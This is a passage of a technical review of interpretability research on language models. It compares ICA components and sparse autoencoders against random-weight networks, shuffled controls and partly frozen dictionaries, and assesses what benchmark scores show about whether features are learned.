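$$\mathrm{ERF}(j)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_j|}\sum_{(x,t)\in\mathcal{E}_j}\mathrm{erf}_j(x,t).$$

The "after" component has an ERF of 1 because the word alone is enough. A component that refers back to a spokesperson has an ERF of 5.3, and a Gemma component that refers back to one of two recently mentioned alternatives has an ERF of 8.6.

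In all three models, components with higher kurtosis needed less context. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of raw values, was between −0.41 and −0.50. Liu and Han suggest that this explains the older link between kurtosis and auto-interpretability scores. If a component responds to one word, that word appears in all its top examples, where people and language models can easily spot it. A component that depends on a whole paragraph is harder to describe from a few short excerpts. On this account, kurtosis predicts how easy a component is to describe partly because components with higher kurtosis tend to depend on less context.

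The labels fit this account. The median excess kurtosis in the sample was about 45 for components with word labels, 13 for those that tracked a text's topic or genre, and 11 for those that tracked a sentence-level property. The experts were still confident about 29 of the 35 topic and sentence components. Ranking the sample by kurtosis would put "after" (298), "end" (268) and "data" (234) at the top, far above cryptography (5.4), immigration policy (6.3) and British public services (6.8). Someone who wants to know what a model represents about the world would probably care more about the last three.

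*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, among 3,072 latents from each of two SAEs, token entropy, a measure of how varied a latent's tokens are, strongly predicted interpretability scores. Latents that were active less often also tended to score higher. If a latent is simply on or off, being on less often means higher kurtosis, so rarity and kurtosis may partly be the same predictor. Separating their effects would require comparing latents that are equally rare and respond to equally varied tokens but differ in kurtosis.

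The ERF correlation may be partly an artefact of the measure. Whitening gives every component's scores a variance of one, so a component with high kurtosis tends to have very large peaks. If the scores at a token were roughly normal, a GPT-2 component would need a score of about 2.3 in absolute value to be among the 15 strongest of 768. If cutting the context removed 80% of each component's score, a peak of 22 would fall to 4.4 and stay above that threshold, while a peak of 8 would fall to 1.6 and drop below it. The first component would then have a smaller ERF even though both depend on context to the same degree. The *Future projects* list on the ICA Lens website includes testing the measure's robustness and comparing different criteria for recovery.

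Locality cannot explain everything that ICA found. Liu and Han gave GPT-2 a paragraph that uses "bank" twice for a financial institution and twice for the edge of a river. The four occurrences have the same embedding, but by layer 10 their strongest components differed. They included "department" and "investment" for the first financial bank, and "crouch, sit" and "body movement" for the grassy bank where someone sits by the river. Word frequency alone cannot produce this difference, because the word is the same. The difference could still come from the words just before "bank", which attention mixes into the activation even in an untrained transformer.

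### Results on benchmarks

Liu and Han also tested the components on two tasks from SAEBench, a widely used set of benchmarks for SAEs. The first, sparse probing, measures how well a text's category can be predicted from a few components, such as whether a news story is world news. The benchmark averages each component's activity over a text, selects the $k$ components whose averages differ most between categories, and trains a simple classifier on them. Across eight datasets, ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently beat principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance.

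ICA's advantage over PCA is the best evidence here that non-Gaussian structure carries useful information, because PCA uses only the covariance, which Gaussian surrogates share with the real data. A random rotation of the whitened activations would have been a more direct comparison, because it would have differed from ICA only in not searching for non-Gaussian directions. Still, the result connects the directions to categories that people chose independently of the model.

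But these categories often differ in vocabulary. If a component responds to one word, its average activity is roughly a count of that word, and counts of a few well-chosen words can separate world news from sport. A component can therefore do well at sparse probing even if it represents nothing more abstract than a word and the network did not learn it.

The second task, targeted probe perturbation, removes the components most associated with a category and measures the damage to classifiers for that category and for the others. A good score means that the intended classifier is damaged much more than the rest. ICA beat public SAEs when the benchmark removed a small or medium number of components, but SAEs matched or beat ICA when it removed more. Removing that many takes out a much larger share of ICA's components than of an SAE's, because ICA has far fewer.

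This result deserves less weight than the first. Chanin (2026) ran the benchmarks five times on the same SAE with different random seeds in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* With 50 latents removed, the average perturbation score was 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. With 500 removed, the score fell as SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes them worse. Chanin recommends against using the perturbation task to evaluate SAEs. Sparse probing was more reliable. With five latents, an accuracy difference of about 0.012 was enough to distinguish two runs.

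Liu and Han cite these problems and treat the task as one diagnostic among several. Even a reliable score would provide little evidence about the use claim, because the benchmark measures changes in added classifiers, not in the model's own predictions.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* leaves open whether ICA is mainly a simple baseline or an underestimated method. The answer depends on how well ICA works as a tool. Even if ICA matched SAEs on every benchmark, that would not show that either method finds features the network learned.

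### The missing controls

Liu and Han did not repeat their analysis on a model with random weights, on shuffled text or on Gaussian surrogates. Their only null comparison for kurtosis was the set of random directions. The follow-up projects on their website include fitting ICA to more models and kinds of activation, but no such controls.

The study has no random-weight control, so it cannot support the claim that the components were learned. Components for "after", "any" or a semicolon might also appear in an untrained copy of GPT-2, because each token has a fixed embedding there too. The 54 word components have excess kurtosis from 4.4 to 298, compared with 5 to 188 in the earlier calculation with random token embeddings. ICA could produce higher values than that calculation by finding directions with less interference than the embeddings. The kurtosis of a word component therefore gives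 little reason to think that training created it.

Shuffling words across documents would test whether heavy tails instead come from token frequency. It would preserve how often each token occurs but destroy topics and grammar. A component for "after" should survive, while the video-game component should disappear if it depends on context. If the shuffled text gave components with similar kurtosis, the heavy tails in the original text would mostly reflect token frequency.

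These omissions do not undermine the labels. If a component responds to video-game writing but not to similar sentences about an office, its label is useful whatever the component's origin. But the study gives no evidence that training produced the components, and its kurtosis figures cannot provide it.

### Kurtosis during training

There is more direct evidence that training makes the directions in image networks less Gaussian. Ricci and colleagues trained three networks (AlexNet, DenseNet121 and ResNet18) on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and saved 50 snapshots of each network's weights. They applied the first-layer filters from every snapshot to random patches of the photographs, scaled each filter's outputs to a variance of one, and averaged the excess kurtosis over all filters.

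The average was close to zero at the start of training, when the weights were still nearly random. In all three networks it rose sharply between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps and then levelled off. In AlexNet, the filters began to look like small oriented edge detectors during the same period and became sharper over the rest of training.

This supports the claim that training shaped the filters, because the photographs and architecture stayed the same while the weights changed. Photographs have heavy-tailed structure, but random filters did not pick it out. ICA finds similar edge detectors in ImageNet patches without training an image classifier, so the structure is in the photographs, and training aligned the filters with it.

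The rise in kurtosis is weaker evidence of what the filters detect than their shapes are. Filters that ignore uniform brightness have heavy-tailed outputs simply because contrast varies across a photograph. If training first taught the filters to ignore uniform brightness, their average kurtosis would rise even before they detected edges.

A similar curve for a language model might start higher. Random filters mix the brightness of many pixels into a nearly Gaussian output, but a language model gives every token its own vector before training begins. In the example with random embeddings, the direction of a token that makes up 1% of the text already had an excess kurtosis of 74. A high value at the end of training would therefore be informative only when compared with the starting value.

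## Experiments on networks with random weights

Other researchers have run the control missing from Liu and Han's study, though with SAEs instead of ICA. They give a network random weights, feed it ordinary text and look for features in its activations. A language model can describe many of the resulting latents about as well as it can describe latents from a trained network. The two kinds of network differ mainly in latents that respond to more than a single word, and an average score can hide that difference.

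### What a random network keeps

A network with random weights is a structured null, a null model that keeps some known sources of non-Gaussian structure and removes the structure that a claim is about. Gaussian surrogates, by contrast, keep only the mean and covariance. A random network lacks only what training would have added to the weights. When it processes real text, the text still has common and rare words, topics and grammar, the tokenizer splits it in the same way, and the architecture has the same nonlinearities, normalisation layers and residual connections.

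Heap and colleagues give a simple reason why sparse structure in the input should survive random weights. Suppose the input is $x=Dz+\varepsilon$, where $z$ is a long list of causes of which few are large at once, the matrix $D$ gives each cause a direction, and $\varepsilon$ is a little Gaussian noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)\,z+W\varepsilon .$$

A random layer changes the directions of the causes $z$ but not the causes themselves. If $z$ records which token is present, each token still has a direction after the layer, though a new one. The activations of an untrained network run on text should therefore also fail the Gaussian test, as they did in the earlier example with random embeddings.

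Random weights also remove the side effects of the optimizer. Drawing every weight independently scatters the large weights that create outlier coordinates, so a random network should not have the outliers that Adam produces. A difference between a trained and a random network can therefore come from those outliers as well as from learned concepts.

### Five versions of each Pythia model

Heap and colleagues worked with Pythia models of five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

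| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomised except embeddings | Learned | Random, matched to the trained weights |
| Fully randomised | Random, matched to the trained embeddings | Random, matched to the trained weights |
| Step 0 | As before training | As before training |
| Noise control | A fresh Gaussian vector at every occurrence | Learned |

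"Matched" means that the entries of each matrix came from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the entries of the trained matrix. The step-0 version was available because Pythia's developers published the models as they were before the first training step.

For every version, the researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream with 100 million tokens from RedPajama, a public collection of training text. They trained an SAE at every layer of the smaller models and at every fourth layer of the largest. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activation had coordinates, and kept only the 32 most active latents for each token.

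They then scored 100 random latents from each SAE with a method called fuzzing. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads passages in which a latent is active and writes a description of the latent. It then sees other passages with marked tokens, which activate the latent in some passages but not in others, and uses the description to judge which passages are marked correctly. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a correctly marked passage gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

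The trained and randomised networks' scores were much closer to each other than to the noise control's. Scores rose with model size in every version except the control. In the largest model, the trained network's scores fell in the later layers, where one might expect training to have had the most interesting effects. Standard measures of SAE quality, such as the share of variance the SAE explains, were also broadly similar for trained and randomised networks.

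The researchers got similar results for two of the models when they used ten times as much SAE training data, and changing the dictionary size or sparsity did not change the order of the versions. On the 1-billion-parameter model, they also tried much smaller SAEs, with only twice as many latents as coordinates and four active latents per token. These SAEs explained clearly less of the variance, but their auto-interpretability scores stayed similar. The score therefore depends only weakly on how well the SAE captures the activations and on whether the network has been trained.

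The results also depend on how the weights are randomized. Networks with matched random weights resembled the trained network more closely than the step-0 networks did, especially in the total size of the SAE's coefficients in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights and the matching procedure preserves the changed size.

### Good scores for wrong descriptions

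A latent can score well by responding to a token regardless of what the token refers to, as two of the latents published with the study show. In the step-0 version of the largest model, a latent at layer 12 responds to the word "trainers". Its top passages are about tennis club staff, medical training devices and running shoes. In the fully randomised version, a latent at layer 20 responds to "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in the name of the comic-book hero Tony Stark.

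The descriptions often claim more than this. With random weights and learned embeddings, one latent at layer 12 responds to "hand". Llama described it as referring to body parts or things held in the hand, although three of the latent's five displayed passages use the phrase "on the other hand". That description still scored 0.917. Another latent at the same layer responds to the ending of "haunted", "vaunted" and "undaunted". Llama wrongly described it as responding to the token "ol", and that description scored 0.926.

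This also happens in the trained network. A latent in its first layer responds to "Kre" in names such as Kreep and Kregen, but scored 0.961 with a description about words that start with "Re". Perhaps a rough description is enough when the incorrect marks fall on very different tokens. In any case, a high fuzzing score is weaker evidence for the concept claim than it appears, because a latent can score high with the wrong description even when people could state what it tracks.

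### Feeding the trained network noise

The noise control tests what a trained network does when tokens have no fixed vectors. Its fuzzing scores were near chance. Heap and colleagues show 16 control latents from the largest model, which scored from 0.39 to 0.57 and averaged 0.49.

The earlier ReLU example shows that nonlinearities acting on noise can produce non-Gaussian activations, but they evidently do not produce latents that a language model can describe from the text. The fully randomised networks show that latents can be describable without learned weights. Giving each token the same vector every time it occurs is enough.

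The design of the control almost guarantees a score near chance. Its input vectors contain no information about which words are in the text, so no description of words could predict the latents. The result is still a useful check on the scoring method, because it shows that Llama does not get good scores for arbitrary patterns.

The control does keep one property of the text, each token's position. A token at the start has nothing before it to attend to, whatever its vector. For three of the displayed latents in later layers, all five passages come from the beginning of a text, so these latents may respond to position. But their descriptions refer to function words and punctuation, and they scored 0.39, 0.44 and 0.51. A score near chance can therefore also mean that the language model missed a pattern that a person could have stated.

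### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues suspected that the trained and random networks had different kinds of latent despite their similar scores. To test this, they measured how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. Take the passages that activate a latent most, and let $p_v$ be the share of its total activation that falls on token $v$. The token entropy is

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v .$$

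Token entropy is zero if a latent responds to only one token, and rises as the latent's activity spreads over more tokens. In the trained networks, it rose from layer to layer. In the randomised networks, it tended to be lower and did not rise like this, so even in late layers most latents responded to only one or a few tokens. The noise control had high entropy throughout.

The displayed latents illustrate the pattern. Each cell below gives the average token entropy (on the paper's scale) and then the average fuzzing score for two latents from the largest model. With only two latents per cell, each average is rough.

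| Layer | Trained | Randomised except embeddings | Noise control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03, score 0.97 | 0.16, score 0.87 | 0.56, score 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.16, score 0.92 | 0.21, score 0.78 | 0.59, score 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.08, score 0.88 | 0.24, score 0.75 | 0.53, score 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.30, score 0.90 | 0.03, score 0.92 | 0.58, score 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.48, score 0.91 | 0.08, score 0.82 | 0.57, score 0.48 |

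High entropy alone does not show that a latent is meaningful, because latents in the noise control also have high entropy. The most informative latents have both high entropy and a high score. Heap and colleagues plotted the two measures against each other for the largest model and found such latents in the trained network. In the randomised networks, latents that responded to a wider variety of tokens generally had worse scores. One latent at layer 20 of the trained network, with an entropy of 0.639 and a score of 0.900, responds to parts of celebrities' names, including Dunham and Jolie. No single token explains a latent like this, so fixed token vectors are not enough to produce it.

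The researchers acknowledge that token entropy is only a rough measure of abstractness. A latent that responds to "bank" only when it means the edge of a river has an entropy of zero, although it depends on context. Responding to several spellings of one word raises a latent's entropy but hardly makes it more abstract.

### Random layers can make noise look sparse

Fixed token vectors explain why a random network has describable latents. They may not fully explain why SAEs can reconstruct its activations from so few latents. Heap and colleagues therefore tested whether random layers add sparsity of their own, using artificial data:

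1. Draw 512 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions, and build each data point from about five of them.
2. For comparison, draw Gaussian data with the same mean and standard deviation.
3. Pass both sets through an untrained two-layer network with a ReLU and 1,024 hidden units.
4. Train SAEs on the inputs and on the outputs, with sparsity penalties of many different strengths.
5. Compare how sparse the coefficients are when the SAEs explain the same share of the variance.

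The SAEs found much sparser descriptions of the constructed inputs than of the Gaussian inputs, as they should. With a suitable penalty and enough latents, they also recovered the original directions almost perfectly. Their descriptions of the network's outputs were only slightly sparser for the constructed data than for the Gaussian data. The random network's outputs were fairly sparse whatever the input was.

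The researchers repeated the test with GloVe vectors, an older set of learned word vectors. These were easier to describe sparsely than Gaussian data, but by a smaller margin than the constructed data. The random network again made both the GloVe vectors and the Gaussian data easier to describe sparsely. The researchers left open whether random transformers mainly preserve the sparse structure of their input or add to it.

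If a random layer can make Gaussian input look sparse, Gaussian surrogates for the layer's output are an unfair comparison, because they match the output's covariance but have not passed through the ReLU. Sending Gaussian data through the same layer, as in this experiment, would be fairer because the ReLU would then affect both sets.

Together with the noise control, the experiment separates sparsity from interpretability, which people often treat as the same property. A random network can make noise sparser, but if the noise is unrelated to the text, the resulting latents still cannot be described in words.

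### An earlier comparison in a one-layer model

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had applied an SAE to a random network two years earlier, in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on the activations of the 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. To make the random version, they shuffled the entries of each trained weight matrix. This keeps the exact distribution of the weights, whereas drawing new Gaussian weights keeps only their mean and variance.

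The median automatic score, a correlation between predicted and actual activations, was higher for the random network than for the trained one. The random network's latents fell into two groups. Many responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature", even when weakly active. These latents are trivial to describe and scored very well. The others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and scored about as badly as ordinary neurons. Among latents that did not respond to a single token, those from the trained network scored higher.

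Two other tests favoured the trained network overall. In one, a team member rated how interpretable sampled latents were without knowing their source. Part of the rating scale concerns a latent's effect on the network's predictions, where latents from a network with random weights score zero, so the comparison is somewhat biased towards the trained network.

In a one-layer model, each latent directly makes some next tokens more likely, and the second test used only these effects. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, the description of a latent and a list of tokens. Half were tokens that the latent promotes and half were random, and Claude had to tell them apart. Its median accuracy was 0.74 for latents from the trained network, 0.53 for individual neurons and 0.5, or chance, for latents from the random network.

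The result for the random network is unsurprising, since nothing connects a latent's activity to its effect when the weights are random. The 0.74 is more informative. The SAE learns only from the activations and never sees the weights that turn them into predictions. If a description written largely from a latent's activity also fits its effect, the match is evidence that training connected the two. The test therefore supports the learning claim better than the activation score does, and it bears on the use claim as well. (The descriptions were not completely independent of the effects, because Claude saw the ten most strongly promoted tokens when it wrote them. The test used other tokens.)

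### The reply about single-token latents

Some SAE researchers have used this earlier result to answer Heap and colleagues. They argue that the scores are similar because single-token latents are the easiest to describe, and random networks have many of them. On this view, the similar averages do not show that SAEs find the same things in both networks.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose 80% of a random network's latents respond to single tokens and score 0.95, while the rest score 0.60. The average is 0.88. Now suppose only 40% of a trained network's latents respond to single tokens and again score 0.95, while the rest score 0.83. The average is also 0.88, even though the latents that don't respond to single tokens are far easier to describe in the trained network than in the random one.

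The reply explains the results well, and Heap and colleagues' own entropy measurements support it. But anyone who makes it concedes that an average auto-interpretability score is not evidence of learning. Trained networks also have single-token latents, especially in their early layers, and these count towards the average as much as any others. In the version published at ICLR 2026, Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using random networks as baselines and developing measures of how abstract a latent is. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing that the network learned.

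### Features chosen before looking

Another way to avoid trivial latents is to specify the features in advance. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) did this in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* with two small transformers, one trained on records of chess games and the other on records of Othello games. Each had eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. The training data contained only lists of moves, not board positions, but earlier research had shown that simple classifiers could recover the board position from the networks' activations.

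The researchers listed every combination of square and piece, such as "a white knight on f3". This gives $64\times12=768$ properties in chess and $64\times2=128$ in Othello. They then trained SAEs on the activations after the sixth layer and measured two things:

- **Coverage.** For each property, find the latent that detects it best, and measure its F1 score, which combines how many of its detections are right with how many cases it finds. Coverage is the average of these best scores.
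- **Board reconstruction.** Use 1,000 games to find latents that are right at least 95% of the time when they indicate a property. Then use only those latents to reconstruct the boards in 1,000 other games, and compute the F1 score.

They did the same with random-weight copies of the networks. The table gives each method's best results, along with those of classifiers trained directly on the board positions.

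| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear classifiers, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

This difference is much clearer than the one in fuzzing scores, especially for reconstruction. In the Othello records, each token names the square where a player placed a disc. A latent for one of these tokens is easy to describe but is a poor detector of the disc's colour twenty moves later, because the opponent may have captured the disc by then. In both games, reconstructing the board requires combining many moves, so single-token latents score poorly. The properties were also fixed in advance, so a language model could not inflate the scores by fitting flattering descriptions to the latents.

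The random networks' coverage is above zero partly because some properties are easy to guess. If a property holds in a fraction $p$ of positions, a detector that is always on has an F1 score of $2p/(1+p)$, which is 0.4 for $p=0.25$ and 0.06 for $p=0.03$. Black discs occupy a given Othello square far more often than a white queen occupies a given chess square, which may explain why the random network did better in Othello.

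The result supports the learning claim for the latents that track the board, though it does not show that an SAE is the best way to find them. The blog post *evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models* reports that individual neurons of the trained Othello network also had quite good coverage without any SAE. A low score for a random network also does not prove that its activations contain no information about the board. In the experiment on castling rights described earlier, classifiers trained with labels could predict some chess properties from a random network's activations. An SAE is trained without labels and may fail to isolate such information even when it is present.

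Language has no equivalent of a complete list of board positions, so this test is difficult to repeat on ordinary text. Someone has to choose which concepts to test, and a trained network may represent others. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for their strategic chess concepts, such as pinned pieces.

### The geometry of the dictionary

A comparison can also leave out descriptions and concepts altogether. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, looked only at how a dictionary's directions are arranged. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose $F$ columns are the directions $\phi_i$ in a space of $d$ dimensions. The leverage of a direction is

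$$h_i=\phi_i^\top(\Phi\Phi^\top)^{-1}\phi_i .$$

It is low if many other directions crowd into the same part of the space, which makes a feature harder to read without interference. The leverages always add up to $d$. From them the researchers compute a ratio that can be written as

$$R=\frac{m-1}{F/d-1},$$

where $m$ is the average of $1/h_i$ over all the directions. The ratio equals 1 if all leverages are the same and is larger if they are uneven. It measures how much interference the best linear readout must accept, relative to the least possible for any dictionary of that size.

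Purely random dictionaries had values between 1.0000 and 1.0005. A value near 1 therefore requires no learning, although some researchers had read it as a sign that training had found an efficient arrangement. Forty released matrices from trained models, most of them SAE dictionaries, had values from 1.0055 to 1.2018, each higher than that of its random counterpart.

The uneven arrangement might have come from the way people train SAEs. To test this, Borobia and colleagues used SAEs trained in the same way on a language model and on a copy with random weights. At all ten layers they compared, the values for the random copy fell back to between 1.0038 and 1.0065. They conclude that the excess reflects what the model learned.

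This is evidence from one pair of models for the learning claim about the dictionary as a whole, but it does not identify which directions training created. A single value also cannot distinguish a trained model from a random one, since the lowest value among the released matrices, 1.0055, lies within the range for the random copy. The unevenness might also come from the covariance of the activations rather than from concepts, because training changes the covariance and an SAE tends to place more directions where the variance is high. Training another SAE on Gaussian surrogates of the trained model's activations would show how much of the unevenness the covariance can produce.

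### What a match with a random network means

A random network's activations still reflect real structure in the text. So if a trained network's latent also appears in a random network, that is evidence against the learning claim but not against the concept claim, as with the semicolon latent described earlier.

Activations in an untrained network can reflect more than single words, because attention mixes in information from earlier tokens even when its weights are random. In a Spanish passage, for example, activations at many positions could carry traces of Spanish words. An SAE might then find a latent that correctly detects Spanish text, even though the network was never trained.

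The claim that a trained network uses a direction also needs separate evidence, because the network may rely on a direction that existed before training. Token embeddings start as random vectors, and later layers can learn to identify a token from its random direction. That direction would have a match in the untrained network, but removing it from the trained network would make the predictions worse.

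Similar averages also do not mean that every latent in the trained network has a counterpart in the random one. To test a particular latent, a researcher would have to search the random network's dictionary for one that is active on the same tokens. A match would count against the claim that the latent reflects something the network learned, but the lack of one would be weaker evidence for that claim, because SAEs trained on the same network can also differ from each other. A formal test would therefore need many randomised networks and a rule for how close a match has to be.

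The version with learned embeddings still contains the results of training. Related words can have similar learned vectors, and the random layers pass these similarities on. If a latent appears in this version but not in the fully randomised one, training may have created it through the embeddings alone. Korznikov and colleagues instead keep the trained network and randomise parts of the SAE's dictionary.

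## Experiments with partly random feature dictionaries

If an SAE's scores depend on finding the right directions, an SAE with mostly random directions should score much worse. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on activations from trained language models. Some of their partly random SAEs scored close to ordinary ones, but the one that came closest overall was also the least random. In two later studies, ordinary SAEs clearly beat fully random dictionaries on some tasks but only barely on others.

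### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues first tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data built from sparse combinations of 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. They counted a direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

The experiments covered four types of SAE, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients for every data point. BatchTopK keeps the largest coefficients across a whole batch, so the number can vary between points. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka SAEs learn several nested dictionaries.

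In the more realistic version of the data, some features occurred much more often than others. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. BatchTopK found 297 of the 3,200 features and JumpReLU found 225, nearly all of them among the most frequent. TopK recovered 43% of the features. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered almost none but still explained 67% of the variance.

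An SAE can therefore rebuild data quite well from the wrong directions. With 32 times as many features as dimensions, many different combinations of directions add up to nearly the same vector. The weaker SAEs recovered few features, but still more than chance would produce. In 100 dimensions, a random direction has less than a one in $10^{20}$ chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature, so a random dictionary would recover none.

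TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. With 100 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.825 for TopK and 0.489 for BatchTopK, although the two explained similar shares of the variance (95% and 89%).

Korznikov and colleagues regard TopK's success as an artefact of the artificial data, because handicapped TopK SAEs score about as well as ordinary ones on real activations. But nobody knows the true features in real activations, so the similar scores could also mean that the metrics fail to detect the better directions that ordinary TopK SAEs learn.

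### Three ways to handicap an SAE

An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues made three variants:

- **Frozen decoder.** They drew the decoder's directions at random and never changed them. Training still fitted the encoder.
- **Frozen encoder.** They drew the encoder's directions at random and never changed them. Training fitted only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
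- **Soft-frozen decoder.** They drew the decoder's directions at random and let training move each one, provided that its cosine with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. Training fitted the encoder freely.

All the variants were trained on 500 million tokens of web text, using activations from two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B. The dictionaries had 32 latents per activation coordinate, or 73,728 latents for Gemma.

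They then compared the variants with fully trained SAEs on four measures. The first was the share of variance explained. For auto-interpretability, a language model described a latent from up to 15 passages, then used the description to predict which of 100 other passages activated it. Half of them did, so guessing scores 0.5. Sparse probing measured how accurately the best single latent, or the best five, could predict a text's category.

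The fourth measure was causal editing. In a sentence about Paris, for example, the benchmark replaces some latents' values with those for Tokyo. A good edit changes the model's output for Paris's country to Japan without changing its outputs for other attributes of Paris. The score is the average of how often the intended attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same.

### Which variant produced which result

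The abstract reports that the handicapped SAEs match fully trained ones in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). These figures come from more than one variant. The table shows results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma, with about 160 active latents per token.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
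|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The probing score of 0.69 came from the frozen decoder, which did much worse than the trained SAE at editing, and the editing score of 0.73 came from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse at probing. Korznikov and colleagues do not say which variant scored 0.87 for interpretability, but it was probably a soft-frozen decoder, since the BatchTopK version scored 0.88. No variant matched the trained SAE on every measure, and both fully frozen variants explained far less of the variance.

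Freezing the decoder also constrains auto-interpretability and probing scores only weakly, because both depend on when a latent is active, and the encoder determines that. Only freezing the encoder makes the latents respond to random directions. The frozen-encoder variant had the lowest single-latent probing score in the table, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for auto-interpretability.

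Still, 30% is high for random directions. Similar tokens have similar activations, so the highest values along a random direction can all fall on related words. Examples from the soft-frozen and frozen-encoder SAEs include latents for future deadlines and for the names of sports teams. Korznikov and colleagues also examined images that activated trained and random SAEs on CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Some trained latents in two of the four layers represented clearer concepts, but many in the other two were ambiguous.

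The researchers made 30 comparisons for each measure across the three layers. The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30, and scored significantly higher on single-latent probing in 21 and on editing in 20. The differences that were not significant may also be real, because the researchers trained each variant only three times, and tests with so few runs can easily miss a difference.

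The editing scores are easy to misread because an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, since it leaves every other attribute alone. On Llama, one of the frozen decoders explained none of the variance and had probing accuracy exactly at chance, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51. The small gaps at these two layers are therefore weak evidence about random directions, since even the trained SAEs hardly edited anything. The comparison is informative only at layer 12 of Gemma, where the soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE.

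The frozen decoder in the table also benefited from having its directions drawn from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the real activations. When the researchers drew directions uniformly from the whole space instead, the explained variance fell from 0.570 to 0.430. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations better than a uniformly random dictionary partly by learning their covariance. Gaussian surrogates have the same covariance, so that advantage would not be evidence of non-Gaussian structure, let alone of concepts.

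### How far a soft-frozen direction can move

A cosine of 0.8 sounds close to the starting point, but it allows a rotation of about 37 degrees. Let $w_0$ be a latent's random starting direction and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it, both of length one. Training can move the latent to

$$w=0.8\,w_0+0.6\,u .$$

This vector has length one, because $0.64+0.36=1$, and its cosine with $w_0$ is exactly 0.8. Training can set $u$ freely, so every latent can have a component of 0.6 along a learned direction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02, so the learned component can be almost 30 times as large as expected by chance. Even the best of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given feature.

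Korznikov and colleagues use a different calculation to argue that the soft-frozen decoder cannot align with meaningful features. They put the probability that any latent can reach a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature below $10^{-315}$. The calculation is correct, but 0.8 is a high threshold. Every latent can still reach about 0.6, and several latents can share one feature.

Suppose $k$ latents each have a component of 0.6 along a feature, and their random parts are perpendicular to the feature and to each other. When we add the latents, the components along the feature reinforce each other and the random parts partly cancel. The best multiple of the sum then explains a share

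$$\frac{0.36\,k}{0.36\,k+0.64}$$

of the feature. One latent explains 36% and six explain 77%. A dictionary with tens of thousands of latents could use this to make up for the constraint, though it might need several latents for what an unconstrained SAE does with one.

The researchers also tightened the constraint. The table adds the largest learned component that each limit allows, and their results for the fully trained SAE and for a frozen decoder initialized with the same kind of uniformly random directions.

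| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest learned component | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Freezing the decoder directions completely caused the largest drops in explained variance and editing. Explained variance fell by 0.16 between no limit and a limit of 0.95, and by another 0.26 when the directions could not move at all. Editing scores fell by 0.04 and then by another 0.12. Small learned adjustments to the decoder clearly matter for both measures. Single-latent probing hardly depends on them, and the frozen decoder scored slightly higher on it than the soft-frozen ones.

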